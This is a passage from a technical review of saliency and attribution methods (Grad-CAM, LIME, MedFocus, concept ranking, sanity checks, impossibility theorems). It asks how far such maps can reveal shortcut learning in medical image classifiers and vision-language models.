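Software draws each mask in 12 ways, including a translucent colour overlay, an outline, a box, and calipers at the two ends of the region's longest axis. The prompt for this step also contains the unmarked image, so no drawing hides anything from the model. With the mask held fixed, Huang and colleagues measured how the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 differed from its accuracy with the overlay, in percentage points:

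| Drawing | Breast ultrasound | Chest X-ray | Polyps | Kidney CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | +0.8 | +6.0 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Box | −0.8 | +6.3 | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Calipers | −0.8 | +14.7 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Enlarged crop | −4.7 | +9.7 | −7.5 | −6.0 |
| Mask without the image | +0.8 | +3.3 | −1.5 | −3.7 |

The small differences are weak evidence of an effect. The 0.8-point difference on breast ultrasound is a single question, and the 6-point drop with calipers on polyps is a net loss of 12 questions. The 14.7-point difference on chest X-rays is much less likely to be due to chance. More answers changed than these differences show, because answers that went from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out in the accuracy.

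Huang and colleagues counted corrected and spoiled answers separately for a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. On chest X-rays, the correct mask changed 8.1 per cent of all answers from wrong to right and 5.7 per cent from right to wrong. Some answers would change anyway, since a model that answers twice does not always give the same answer. When the same model chose between two of its own answers without a mask, it corrected 3.8 per cent and spoiled 3.3 per cent. On polyp images, it corrected 12.5 per cent and spoiled 6.0 per cent with the mask, against 6.5 and 6.0 per cent without it. The masks therefore seem to have produced real corrections on both image types, while spoiling more answers than ordinary variation would only on chest X-rays.

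A further-trained version of the model, tested on all 2,494 questions, answered 68.2 per cent correctly without a mask, 70.2 per cent with masks from a segmenter and 64.2 per cent with randomly chosen wrong masks. The model therefore follows the mask to some extent even when it marks the wrong place. A correct outline beside an answer does not show what information the model took from the region. The same outline can accompany a right or wrong answer, depending on whether the developer marked the region with calipers or a crop.

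### Boxes from the model itself

Many vision-language models can write the coordinates of a box. Xiong and colleagues used this ability in one of the methods they compared, asking each model to list boxes around the evidence that supported its answer. In a variant, the model named the region in words and MedSAM outlined it.

A box of this kind is the model's answer to a further question. The model may compute it from the same internal features that led to "yes", but a model that says "yes" to every question about heart size could also draw a good box around the heart, because it has learned where hearts are. If the model writes the box before the answer, the answer can depend on the coordinates, as it can on any earlier text, whereas a box written afterwards can be fitted to the answer.

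A developer can distinguish these possibilities with a counterfactual edit. If they shrink the heart in the image and the box shrinks too but the answer stays "yes", the model used the heart's outline for the box and not for the answer.

A poor bounding box is also ambiguous, because a model may use a region correctly and still write inaccurate coordinates. In Xiong and colleagues' comparison, the models' own boxes matched the relevant regions much less closely than the outlines MedSAM drew from the models' descriptions, so inaccurate coordinates may explain part of the mismatch.

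### Hiding segments one by one or in groups

The third procedure goes back to LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, small patches of similar pixels. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) shows an image that the Quickshift algorithm divides into 84 of them.
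2. Make many copies of the image and hide a random selection of superpixels in each. *GLIME* (2023) lists the usual fillings: black, a blurred version of the patch, or its average colour.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the score.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

The formula is

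score ≈ b₀ + Σ_j b_j z_j

where z_j is 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The coefficient b_j is the importance of that superpixel, and the map usually highlights the five or so with the largest positive coefficients. The default settings that *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, so one explanation takes about 1,000 runs of the model.

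*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows experimentally that, for sufficiently smooth models, LIME's coefficients resemble the scores from integrated gradients, a gradient method, added up over each superpixel. For such models, LIME differs from that method mainly in scoring superpixels instead of individual pixels.

Superpixels come from an algorithm that groups pixels by local similarity, without using anatomical information. If a faint heart border falls inside one superpixel, LIME's coefficients cannot separate the border from its surroundings. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared several superpixel algorithms on malaria images and found that LIME's explanations differed between them.

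Later methods replace superpixels with whole objects. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, uses one model to detect objects and SAM to outline them, then hides the objects in different combinations. Each object receives a Shapley value, the average change in the answer when that object is added to those already visible, over all possible orders of adding them. PixelSHAP measures the change by turning the original and new answers into vectors and comparing their directions.

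Comparing answers by text similarity works with commercial models that provide only text output, but it is a rough measure. "The heart is enlarged" and "the heart is not enlarged" differ by one word and may have similar vectors, so a reversed diagnosis could be scored as a smaller change than a harmless rewording.

Goldshmidt also compared ways of hiding an object. An exact mask leaves a silhouette, from which the model may still recognize the object. A rectangular box removes the silhouette but often covers parts of neighbouring objects. A third method covers the box except where it overlaps those neighbours. With GPT-4o, PixelSHAP ranked the expected object first in 57.6 per cent of cases with exact masks, 53.2 per cent with boxes and 60.6 per cent with the third method. Choosing the object nearest the centre succeeded in 37.5 per cent. GPT-4o had named the expected object when it wrote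 the questions, so these figures measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### MedFocus: hiding named anatomy

MedFocus, by Xiong and colleagues, applies the same idea to chest X-rays with a fixed list of 11 regions. Eight are the left and right lungs, clavicles, hilar structures (where vessels and airways enter the lungs) and costophrenic angles (where the diaphragm meets the ribs). The other three are the cardiac silhouette, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and the upper mediastinum.

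It first has to find these regions in the patient's X-ray. It starts from 16 normal X-rays on which all 11 are already marked and picks the one that most resembles the patient's. It then uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Here the distributions are the brightness of the two images. If T_ij is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i of the reference to pixel j of the patient's image, and C_ij is the squared distance between them, MedFocus looks for the T that minimizes

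Σ C_ij T_ij + λ₁ KL(brightness sent ‖ reference) + λ₂ KL(brightness received ‖ patient)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as two distributions differ. Ordinary optimal transport requires the brightness sent and received to match the two images exactly. A greatly enlarged heart, which adds white to the image, could then receive brightness from neighbouring structures, along with their labels. MedFocus uses an unbalanced version, which allows a mismatch but penalizes it through the two KL terms. An extra smoothing term makes the problem quick to solve.

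Each reference pixel carries its region's label along with its brightness. To locate the heart, MedFocus adds up the heart-labelled brightness arriving at each pixel of the patient's X-ray and keeps the smallest set of pixels that holds 75 per cent of the total. This set has ragged edges, so MedFocus draws a box around it and passes that to MedSAM, which returns a cleaner mask.

MedFocus then blacks out the bounding box of each region in turn. It also blacks out four pairs together: both lungs, both clavicles, both hilar regions and both costophrenic angles. This makes 15 altered images. For each one, it does not let the model write a new answer. It feeds in the original answer word by word (strictly, token by token) and records how probable each word still is. The score of region c is

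Δ_c = Σ_t max(0, log p_t − log p_t,c)

where p_t is the probability of word t with the original image and p_t,c its probability with region c hidden. The maximum discards any word that becomes more probable. The region or pair with the largest score becomes the explanation, and MedFocus reports its name and its box.

In a made-up example, the answer consists of the words "heart", "enlarged" and "yes":

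| Word | Original | Heart hidden | Drop in log | Left lung hidden | Drop in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0 |
| enlarged | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| yes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Score | | | 1.39 | | 0.18 |

MedFocus selects the heart, but the heart's whole score comes from the two words before "yes". Hiding the heart made "yes" itself slightly more probable. A developer who wants to know what the verdict depends on therefore has to look at the drop in probability for each word, which MedFocus also provides.

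Before it names a region, MedFocus converts each score to a ratio, r_c = exp(−Δ_c). If every ratio is at least 0.75, it treats the answer as not depending on any single region and highlights the entire image. In the example, the ratio is 0.25 for the heart and 0.83 for the left lung, so of these two, only the heart is low enough to be named.

For a one-word answer, the ratio is the share of the answer's probability that remains after a region is hidden. If hiding the heart lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.70, the ratio is 0.78 and the heart does not qualify. If it lowers the probability to 0.60, the ratio is 0.67 and the heart qualifies, even though "yes" is still the more probable answer. MedFocus can therefore select a region even when hiding it would not change the answer.

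A long answer passes the threshold more easily because each word can raise the score but never lower it. If 30 words each lose 1 per cent of their probability, the ratio is already 0.74. Xiong and colleagues report that the "no region" result was much rarer when models reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently. Some of the difference may instead come from summing the score over more words.

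### Causes that hiding segments can miss

A method that hides segments can only find causes among the segments it hides. MedFocus has no region for a pacemaker, so if a pacemaker led the model to answer "yes", hiding the anatomical box that covered it would probably cause the largest drop, and the explanation would be a lung or a clavicle. If the cue is an "R" in the corner of the film, outside every box, MedFocus may highlight the whole image, as it also does when the model ignores the image and answers from the question.

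Boxes make the region names even less precise. The left lung curves around the heart, so a rectangle that covers the lung will usually cover part of the heart as well. The named regions can also be too large for small findings. When Xiong and colleagues asked about a nodule or mass, MedFocus highlighted lung-sized regions for all the models they compared, because its list has nothing smaller in that area. They note that users could add finer regions if reliable masks for them exist.

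Hiding a region also makes the image unnatural, so the model may react to the covering itself, as in any occlusion test. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* addresses this with LIME-G, a version of LIME that fills the gaps with synthesized content. But when Xiong and colleagues used an image editor to replace the region with healthy-looking tissue, this located the relevant regions less accurately than plain black boxes did. They also compared blacking out the selected region with blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region hidden and 0.57 with the other box hidden. Some difference was expected because MedFocus selects the region that lowers the probability most when hidden.

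Hiding one region at a time can also miss evidence that appears in several places. Suppose both lungs show pneumonia and the score for "yes" is 3 if either lung is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding one lung changes nothing, so each appears irrelevant. Hiding both lowers the score by 3, which MedFocus would detect because it tests the lungs as a pair. Shapley values give each lung 1.5 without needing a list of pairs, but they require more combinations. Eleven regions have 2,048 possible combinations of hidden and visible, while MedFocus tries only 15, which keeps its average time to 1.65 seconds per X-ray.

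Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, can be judged by the cardiothoracic ratio, which compares the heart's width with the chest's. Hiding either the heart or the chest could destroy this comparison, but MedFocus reports only the region or pair of regions with the largest score, and none of its four pairs includes the heart. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that its current regions limit it in such cases. Even if the model measured both widths correctly, MedFocus might outline only the heart, and a separate segmenter would draw the same outline without running the vision-language model.

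## The case for maps as an inspection tool

A map with these faults can still help someone find problems in a model. Without one, a user is often left "staring at an incoherent output, wondering why", as Selvaraju and colleagues put it. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, while a patch-by-patch occlusion test on MedGemma's grid needs 256 extra runs. A developer can also start from a single failure, without collecting a labelled test set, and use the map to form a specific hypothesis to test, such as that the model may be relying on the pacemaker.

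Selvaraju and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation depends on how good the model is. If the model is weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find out how it fails. If it is about as good as people, they should help users trust it to the right degree. If it is much better, as in chess, they could teach people to play. The case for using maps for inspection depends only on the first purpose, helping researchers find failures. In practice, users see maps too, since commercial software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis typically displays them, according to *Refining Tuberculosis Detection in CXR Imaging*.

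### Doctors, nurses and hairstyles

The best-known success comes from the Grad-CAM paper. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on a large collection of labelled photographs, to distinguish doctors from nurses. They trained it on the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The classifier did well on other images from the same search engine but was only 82 per cent accurate on a gender-balanced test set.

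The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. This fitted the classifier's errors, which included labelling several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. It also fitted the training data, in which 78 per cent of the doctor images showed men and 93 per cent of the nurse images showed women. Selvaraju and colleagues added male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy rose to 90 per cent. Instead of changing the data, some later researchers train models on the maps directly.

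The rise in accuracy is better evidence of the shortcut than the maps are, because rebalancing the genders should have made little difference to a classifier that ignored gender. It isn't conclusive, since the new photographs may also have included more varied clothes and settings. A table of accuracy by gender would have revealed the problem without a map, but only if someone had already thought to check gender. Probably the best argument for using a map is that it can reveal a problem like this before anyone suspects it.

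The maps also exposed right answers with bad reasons. For one photograph of a nurse, both classifiers answered correctly, but the map highlighted the face for the biased classifier and the short sleeves for the retrained one. On photographs of doctors, the retrained classifier's maps highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope. (A white coat is a better clue than a haircut, though people other than doctors wear them.)

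*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) extends this from single maps to counts across a doctor-nurse dataset. It takes the predictions whose Grad-CAM maps fell on the face, head, hair or gendered headwear and calculates the share that were wrong. That share was much higher for the groups that the bias disadvantaged, as expected, because a classifier that relies on hair will usually classify male doctors correctly and female doctors incorrectly.

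Checking thousands of maps by eye is slow, so Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, used a vision-language model instead. They blacked out the parts of each image with low scores on the map and had the model rate, from zero to five, how well the rest supported the classifier's label. They then trained 31 classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, some of them on data in which every cat picture had a red dot in the top right corner. For each classifier, they took 20 training images and counted those where the classifier's label was wrong or the rating was low. Classifiers trained with the dot tended to have higher counts, with a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value. The count can therefore help researchers choose which classifiers to examine, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two groups. In a separate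 check, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the researchers' ratings, which had an average correlation of 0.71 with one another. Nguyen and colleagues recommend the method only as a supporting tool for a researcher who makes the decisions.

### Captions and questions

Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to captioning and visual question answering from the start. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the map covered both and left out a nearby woman the caption did not mention.

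Selvaraju and colleagues' question-answering examples are closer to debugging. They asked "Is the person riding the waves?" of three versions of one model, each with a different image network. Two versions wrongly answered "no", and their maps mainly highlighted the person. The third answered "yes", and its map covered the area around him. When asked what a person was hitting, one version answered "tennis ball", but its map did not highlight the ball. They concluded that the model had guessed from the context and warned that such a model could be risky in real use. The map alone cannot prove that it guessed, but a developer could check by erasing the ball and asking again.

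Maps can reveal flaws in the test as well as in the model. VGG-16 labelled one photograph "sandbar" when the correct label was "volcano". The "sandbar" map covered the foreground, and the "volcano" map covered the volcano. The picture plausibly contained both, so the error came partly from a test that allowed only one label. A developer who had seen the maps might correct the test before trying to fix the network.

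### A tube and a collapsed lung

In a more recent case, a classifier received a chest X-ray with its written report and predicted pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, although the report ruled it out. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, traced the prediction to a tube in the image. When they removed the tube, the prediction changed to pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. Classifiers are known to use chest drains as a shortcut for predicting pneumothorax.

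Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, uses no gradients. Generative models propose small edits to the image and the text, and the method searches for a pair of edits that changes the prediction. It then measures the score v of the original prediction for all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The score is the log-odds, the logarithm of the prediction's probability divided by the probability of everything else. The contributions of the image, the text and their interaction are

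image = v(original image, edited text) − v(both edited)

text = v(edited image, original text) − v(both edited)

interaction = v(both original) − v(both edited) − image − text

Suppose the score is 2.0 with the original image and text, 1.7 with only the original image, −0.8 with only the original text and −1.0 with both edited. The image then contributes 2.7, the text 0.2 and their interaction 0.1, or 90, 7 and 3 per cent of the 3.0 difference between the original and fully edited scores. In the pneumothorax case, the shares were 86.8, 12 and 1.2 per cent.

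An answer about an X-ray should depend on the X-ray, so a large image share is not in itself a fault. The method therefore compares each case with a reference population of the classifier's other predictions and flags cases with unusual contributions. The edited region then shows a reviewer where to look.

The tube is a single example. The measured results come from shortcuts that Hasić and colleagues planted. One was a hospital marker, added to 6 per cent of 2,182 X-ray studies as a cue for "abnormal". The average image share was 18.8 per cent for X-rays without the marker and 77.7 per cent for those on which the classifier followed it. At one threshold, the method flagged every marked case and none of the unmarked ones. But there were only 10 unmarked X-rays, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

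The edited regions overlapped well with the planted markers, scoring 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Input×Gradient, a simple saliency method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, scored 0.00, which weakens the case for gradient maps in general. The overlap score penalizes near misses heavily when targets are small, and a near miss might still have drawn attention to the right corner. Even so, at least some maps can miss a shortcut in one well-defined place.

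The change from pneumothorax to pleural effusion is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the method searches for edits that change the prediction. It found one in 98.5 per cent of the X-ray cases for which Hasić and colleagues measured this. The change is suspicious because removing a tube was enough to cause it. A developer could test this suspicion further by making a control edit to the same X-ray and by removing tubes from other patients' X-rays. Hasić and colleagues caution that a changed prediction does not guarantee that the edit is clinically valid.

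### Ink on the skin

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, use gradients to find shortcuts without drawing a map. Their method ranks words by how strongly the corresponding visual concept affects an answer across a set of images:

1. An image-text matching model of the CLIP type scores every image against each word in a list of up to 20,000.
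2. For each word k, a linear regression finds the direction v_k in the target model's internal vectors that best predicts those scores.
3. The method computes how fast the log-probability S of an answer, such as "malignant", rises along that direction, and averages the result over the N images.
4. It repeats the process on resampled sets of images and keeps the words whose effect is reliably different from zero, after a correction for testing so many.

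The effect of word k is

ψ_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∇S(a_i) · v_k

where a_i is the target model's internal vector for image i.

OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model, had to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. Two of the words that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", the medical terms for spots of bleeding under the skin. The images that best matched these words instead showed blue or purple ink. Dermatologists often use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so it is a sign that a doctor was already worried about the lesion.

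The ranking also predicted that ink would raise the probability of "malignant" on darker skin whether or not the prompt contained worked examples, but on lighter skin only without them. Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of plain skin, drew four purple dots on each and found this pattern. The test is more convincing because the ranking predicted no effect in one case, when the dots could easily have raised the probability in every case. They did not try dots of another colour. The pictures also contained no lesions, so the test does not show how often ink would reverse an answer about a real patient.

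On chest X-rays, the word "wiring" ranked highly, and the best-matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut. But they ran their editing experiments only on skin images, so the shortcut on X-rays is strongly suspected but unconfirmed.

In both the doctor-nurse and ink investigations, a surprising result suggested a cause, and the researchers then ran a different kind of test that could have proved them wrong. Janizek and colleagues describe their method as a way to generate hypotheses that people must interpret and validate, and a saliency map offers developers much the same thing.

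### Alarming and reassuring maps

A map that highlights the wrong part of an image is a good reason to investigate the model, but one that highlights the relevant region rules out very little, because a model can produce it whether or not it uses the evidence.

An odd map can be much stronger evidence about a model than a sensible one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 per cent of models answer a certain question from a shortcut, and that the map highlights an unexpected region for 40 per cent of these models and 5 per cent of the others. An odd map then raises the probability of a shortcut from 20 to 67 per cent, while a sensible map lowers it only to 14 per cent.

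The difference depends on how rarely sound models produce odd maps. Grad-CAM's averaging step or a badly chosen layer could make odd maps much more common. If 30 per cent of sound models produced an odd map, seeing one would raise the probability of a shortcut only to 25 per cent, and developers would spend much of their time on false alarms.

Looking at additional sensible maps helps less than one might hope. If a method's maps are too coarse to separate a pacemaker lead from the heart on one X-ray, they will probably be too coarse on the next hundred.

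A saliency map can highlight the right object for an answer that the model has all but excluded. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so slightly that a person would not notice, but VGG-16 then classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell to less than one in a quadrillion, yet the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to such alterations. The map is useful to a developer because it shows that the network still responds to the cat.

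False reassurance is also a worse mistake than a false alarm because it can leave a shortcut in place. People can therefore defend using maps to inspect a model even if they don't trust maps as grounds for approving it. Whether maps help people judge models is a separate question, which researchers have studied with human subjects.

### What a map cannot locate

Gradient and attention maps require access to a model's internals. *LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes them as unsuitable as general-purpose tools for auditing black-box systems, and Janizek and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their ranking method. A hospital that can use a commercial model only through a web service usually cannot produce a Grad-CAM map for it.

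Query-based methods avoid this problem but require more computation. LEMON extends LIME to inputs that combine images with text and, like LIME, runs the model repeatedly for each explanation. Hasić and colleagues tested their method on a commercial model through its API, using 47 dermatology cases, but they needed the probabilities of the answer choices, which a provider may not supply. In their experiments, generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per input on one GPU.

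Other shortcuts have no location of their own. Janizek and colleagues give the example of an image's overall brightness, which no particular set of pixels contains. They also point out that even when a map highlights the right object, it cannot show which property of the object mattered. In the heart example, one model might use the heart's width, while another might respond to the contrast along the heart's border because the hospital whose scanner produces sharper borders also sees sicker patients. Both models could produce a map that highlights the border. The same problem arises with texture, and a finer grid would not solve it.

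Concept ranking can pick up some of these properties. On the skin images, it showed that OpenFlamingo assigned lower probabilities of malignancy when the background was a face or scalp, a cue spread over much of the picture. But in tests with simple synthetic shapes, it failed on the two pairs of features that concerned position (left versus right and top versus bottom). Janizek and colleagues note that saliency maps do well at this task, so a developer with access to the model has reason to use both.

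## The case that no map can certify use of the evidence

Canepa, Singh and Sowmya (2023), in *Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain*, trained a model to answer questions about medical images and used Grad-CAM for "evidence verification". Their best version answered 60 per cent of the test questions correctly, but only 8 per cent of those that asked what was abnormal. In one example, the model confused spondylolysis, a small fracture in a vertebra, with spondylolisthesis, in which a vertebra slips forward. The map highlighted the part of the spine where the two disorders differ. Canepa and colleagues concluded that the model was "doing the correct reasoning on the image" and needed more training data.

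Sceptics reject the step from the highlighted spine to the reasoning. A map can certify that a model used the evidence only if a model that did not use it would have produced a different map. They have three reasons to doubt that it would:

1. A map marks locations, but evidence is what the image shows at a location.
2. A gradient describes very small changes, but removing the evidence is a large change.
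3. Rescaling gives every map a hottest spot, even when the image hardly affected the answer.

### One map, several explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that knowing where a network looks does not tell a user what it does with that part of the image. Suppose two models measure the width of the heart in the same way. One answers "yes, enlarged" when the heart is wide, but the other has learned the rule backwards and answers "no". For a patient with a wide heart, each model's score for its own answer rises with the same measurement, so the maps of the two answers are identical even though the "no" is wrong.

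The map of the spine is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have used the vertebrae but misinterpreted them, as Canepa and colleagues thought, or it may have recognized a picture of a spine and named a disorder often associated with such pictures.

The wording of the question can also decide the answer without affecting the map. Suppose the answer margin for "yes" is

margin = q + c × h(image)

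where q is the contribution of the wording, h is 1 for an enlarged heart and −1 for a normal one, and c is the weight the model gives to the image. Two models might compute h in exactly the same way but have different values of q and c:

| Model | q | c | Margin, enlarged heart | Margin, normal heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the heart | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Relies on the wording | 3 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |

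The gradient of the margin with respect to the image is c times the gradient of h, because the wording term does not vary with the pixels. Rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 then cancels c, so the two models have identical maps, even though the second answers "yes" for every patient.

A shared colour scale would show that the raw gradients of these two models differ by a factor of 20. But a raw gradient can also be small because the score has levelled off, and no colour scale can recover q. Real models don't simply add the effects of wording and image, so their gradients may reflect some of the wording's influence, but this isn't guaranteed.

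### Small changes and large ones

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a plain gradient can perfectly separate models that react to a feature from models that do not, provided the change in the feature is small enough. Shrinking an enlarged heart to a normal width is too large a change for this result to apply.

What a gradient reveals about larger changes depends on how simple the model is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. They become informative for restricted classes, such as functions with smooth gradients. A function can also look simple from a distance and still mislead. For example, let r be the cardiothoracic ratio and let

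score = 10r + 0.01 sin(5000r)

Raising r by 0.1 raises the score by about 1, while the ripple adds or subtracts at most 0.01. But the ripple is so steep that the slope at a single point can be anything from −40 to 60. A gradient taken where the slope is negative would suggest that a wider heart counts against "yes". SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, can reduce this error, but a developer who doesn't know the model well cannot tell whether the averaging is sufficient.

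### Scrambling the model

A map can also fail much more crudely, by hardly depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this failure.

In one test, they replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a photograph classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks until every learned weight was gone. In the other, they shuffled the labels of small pictures of digits and clothing and trained networks on the result. These networks memorized the shuffled labels, with more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change in both tests.

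Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when layers were given random weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave nearly the same map however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, did too. With integrated gradients, the signs of the map's values became unrelated to the original ones almost at once, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph after several blocks were given random weights.

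Adebayo and colleagues say the bird stays visible because of the last step of integrated gradients, which multiplies the gradients by the pixel values. Multiplying even a random gradient by a picture leaves much of the picture visible. They also ran an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. A crisp outline of the heart on a saliency map could therefore come from the X-ray alone.

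Grad-CAM passed, but on SSIM, a numerical measure of how similar two images look, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may simply be because SSIM scores smooth blobs as similar to one another.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, presents the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing isn't sufficient, because the test only compares a trained model with a randomized one. A model that measures the heart and a model that looks for pacemakers both differ from a random network, so a map can change as the test requires for both and still misdescribe either. A program that placed a red blob at coordinates calculated from the model's weights would also pass. Grad-CAM passes even though its averaging step can put the brightest spot where nothing affects the score, as the two-by-two example showed.

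Failing the weight test may be weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task confounds the test, and describes tasks on which Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They tested only image classifiers, so a vision-language model needs its own check.

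### Methods that disagree

If several methods pass, a developer still has to choose one. In 2026, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, compared 11 methods on photographs and ten sets of medical images. They used three models: ResNet-50, a convolutional network; ViT-Base, a vision transformer; and the image encoder of CLIP. They scored each method on six measures and averaged its ranks. The overall positions of three of the methods were:

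| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A developer who picked SmoothGrad for its record on ResNet-50 would have chosen badly for the transformer.

Tests intended to measure faithfulness also rank methods differently on a single model. An insertion test starts from an empty or degraded image, restores pixels in the map's order of importance, and records how quickly the model's confidence recovers. A deletion test removes pixels in the same order and records how quickly confidence falls. With ViT-Base on photographs, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all 11 methods, 0.525, compared with 0.390 for Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients. Guided IG had the best deletion score, 0.068, compared with 0.138 for Grad-CAM (lower is better).

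The exact ranks may be unreliable. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives Grad-CAM's average rank for ResNet-50 on photographs as 2.67 in the main text and 4.50 in the supplement. In the supplement's photograph results, two of the six measures also have identical values in every row, although by definition one tracks the model's confidence and the other tracks whether its answer is correct. The averages may therefore count one measure twice.

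Kowsar and colleagues also left out the cases that matter most here. They discarded CLIP's text encoder, so the wording of a question could not affect the maps. They excluded both chest X-ray datasets because the models' predictions on them were too unbalanced, and they scored maps only for correct answers. Clinicians would most like a map to help them spot wrong answers, but the benchmark provides no evidence on whether any method does this.

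Two methods can disagree and both be accurate if they measure different things, as a gradient and an occlusion test do. But anyone who wants to certify a model with a map first has to show that the chosen method works on that model and that kind of image. The obvious way to show this is to change the image and see what happens to the answer, which already tests the model directly.

Comparing the maps of different models leads to a similar problem. *Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) applies Grad-CAM to five lung CT classifiers whose accuracy ranged from 83 to 89 per cent. The maps for one classifier often highlighted the edges of the scan, while those for another highlighted the tumours. The evidence is thin, since the discussion of the maps rests on ten images and the abstract calls Grad-CAM less faithful for the same transformer that the text praises for precision. But even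 a more thorough study could not determine from the maps alone whether the first classifier had learned a shortcut or Grad-CAM had misrepresented it.

### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients should handle large changes better than a plain gradient because it follows the score from a baseline to the image. The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows a drawback of this approach. Attribution methods give each input feature a number φ, and the theorem covers those that have two properties.

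A method is complete if the numbers add up to the model's score minus its average score on the baseline:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

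Completeness is what allows integrated gradients to credit a very large heart with the whole rise in the score. But if there is only one feature, completeness fixes its number entirely. The number has to equal the score for the patient minus the score at the baseline, whatever the score does close to the patient. For a patient with a ratio of 0.70 and a baseline of 0.40, four hypothetical models give:

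| Score at 0.40 | Score at 0.70 | As the ratio rises slightly from 0.70 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | score stays the same | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | score rises | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | score falls | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | score stays the same | 0 |

A model can receive an attribution of 2 whether it ignores small changes in this patient's heart, responds to them correctly or responds in the wrong direction. The models in the top and bottom rows may behave identically on inputs close to this patient's and still receive different attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to extend this construction to inputs with many features.

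They state the result as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model reacts when a feature moves within a certain distance of its present value. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly says "it reacts", in the worst case over all models that do. Specificity is the probability that the user correctly says "it doesn't", in the worst case over all models that don't. Then

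specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and says "it reacts" nine times out of ten has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1. These values reach the limit, so in the worst case using the attribution is no better than guessing.

The theorem requires three conditions. The feature must be free to vary around its current value. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in a given way near the patient and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but a class containing only linear models does not.

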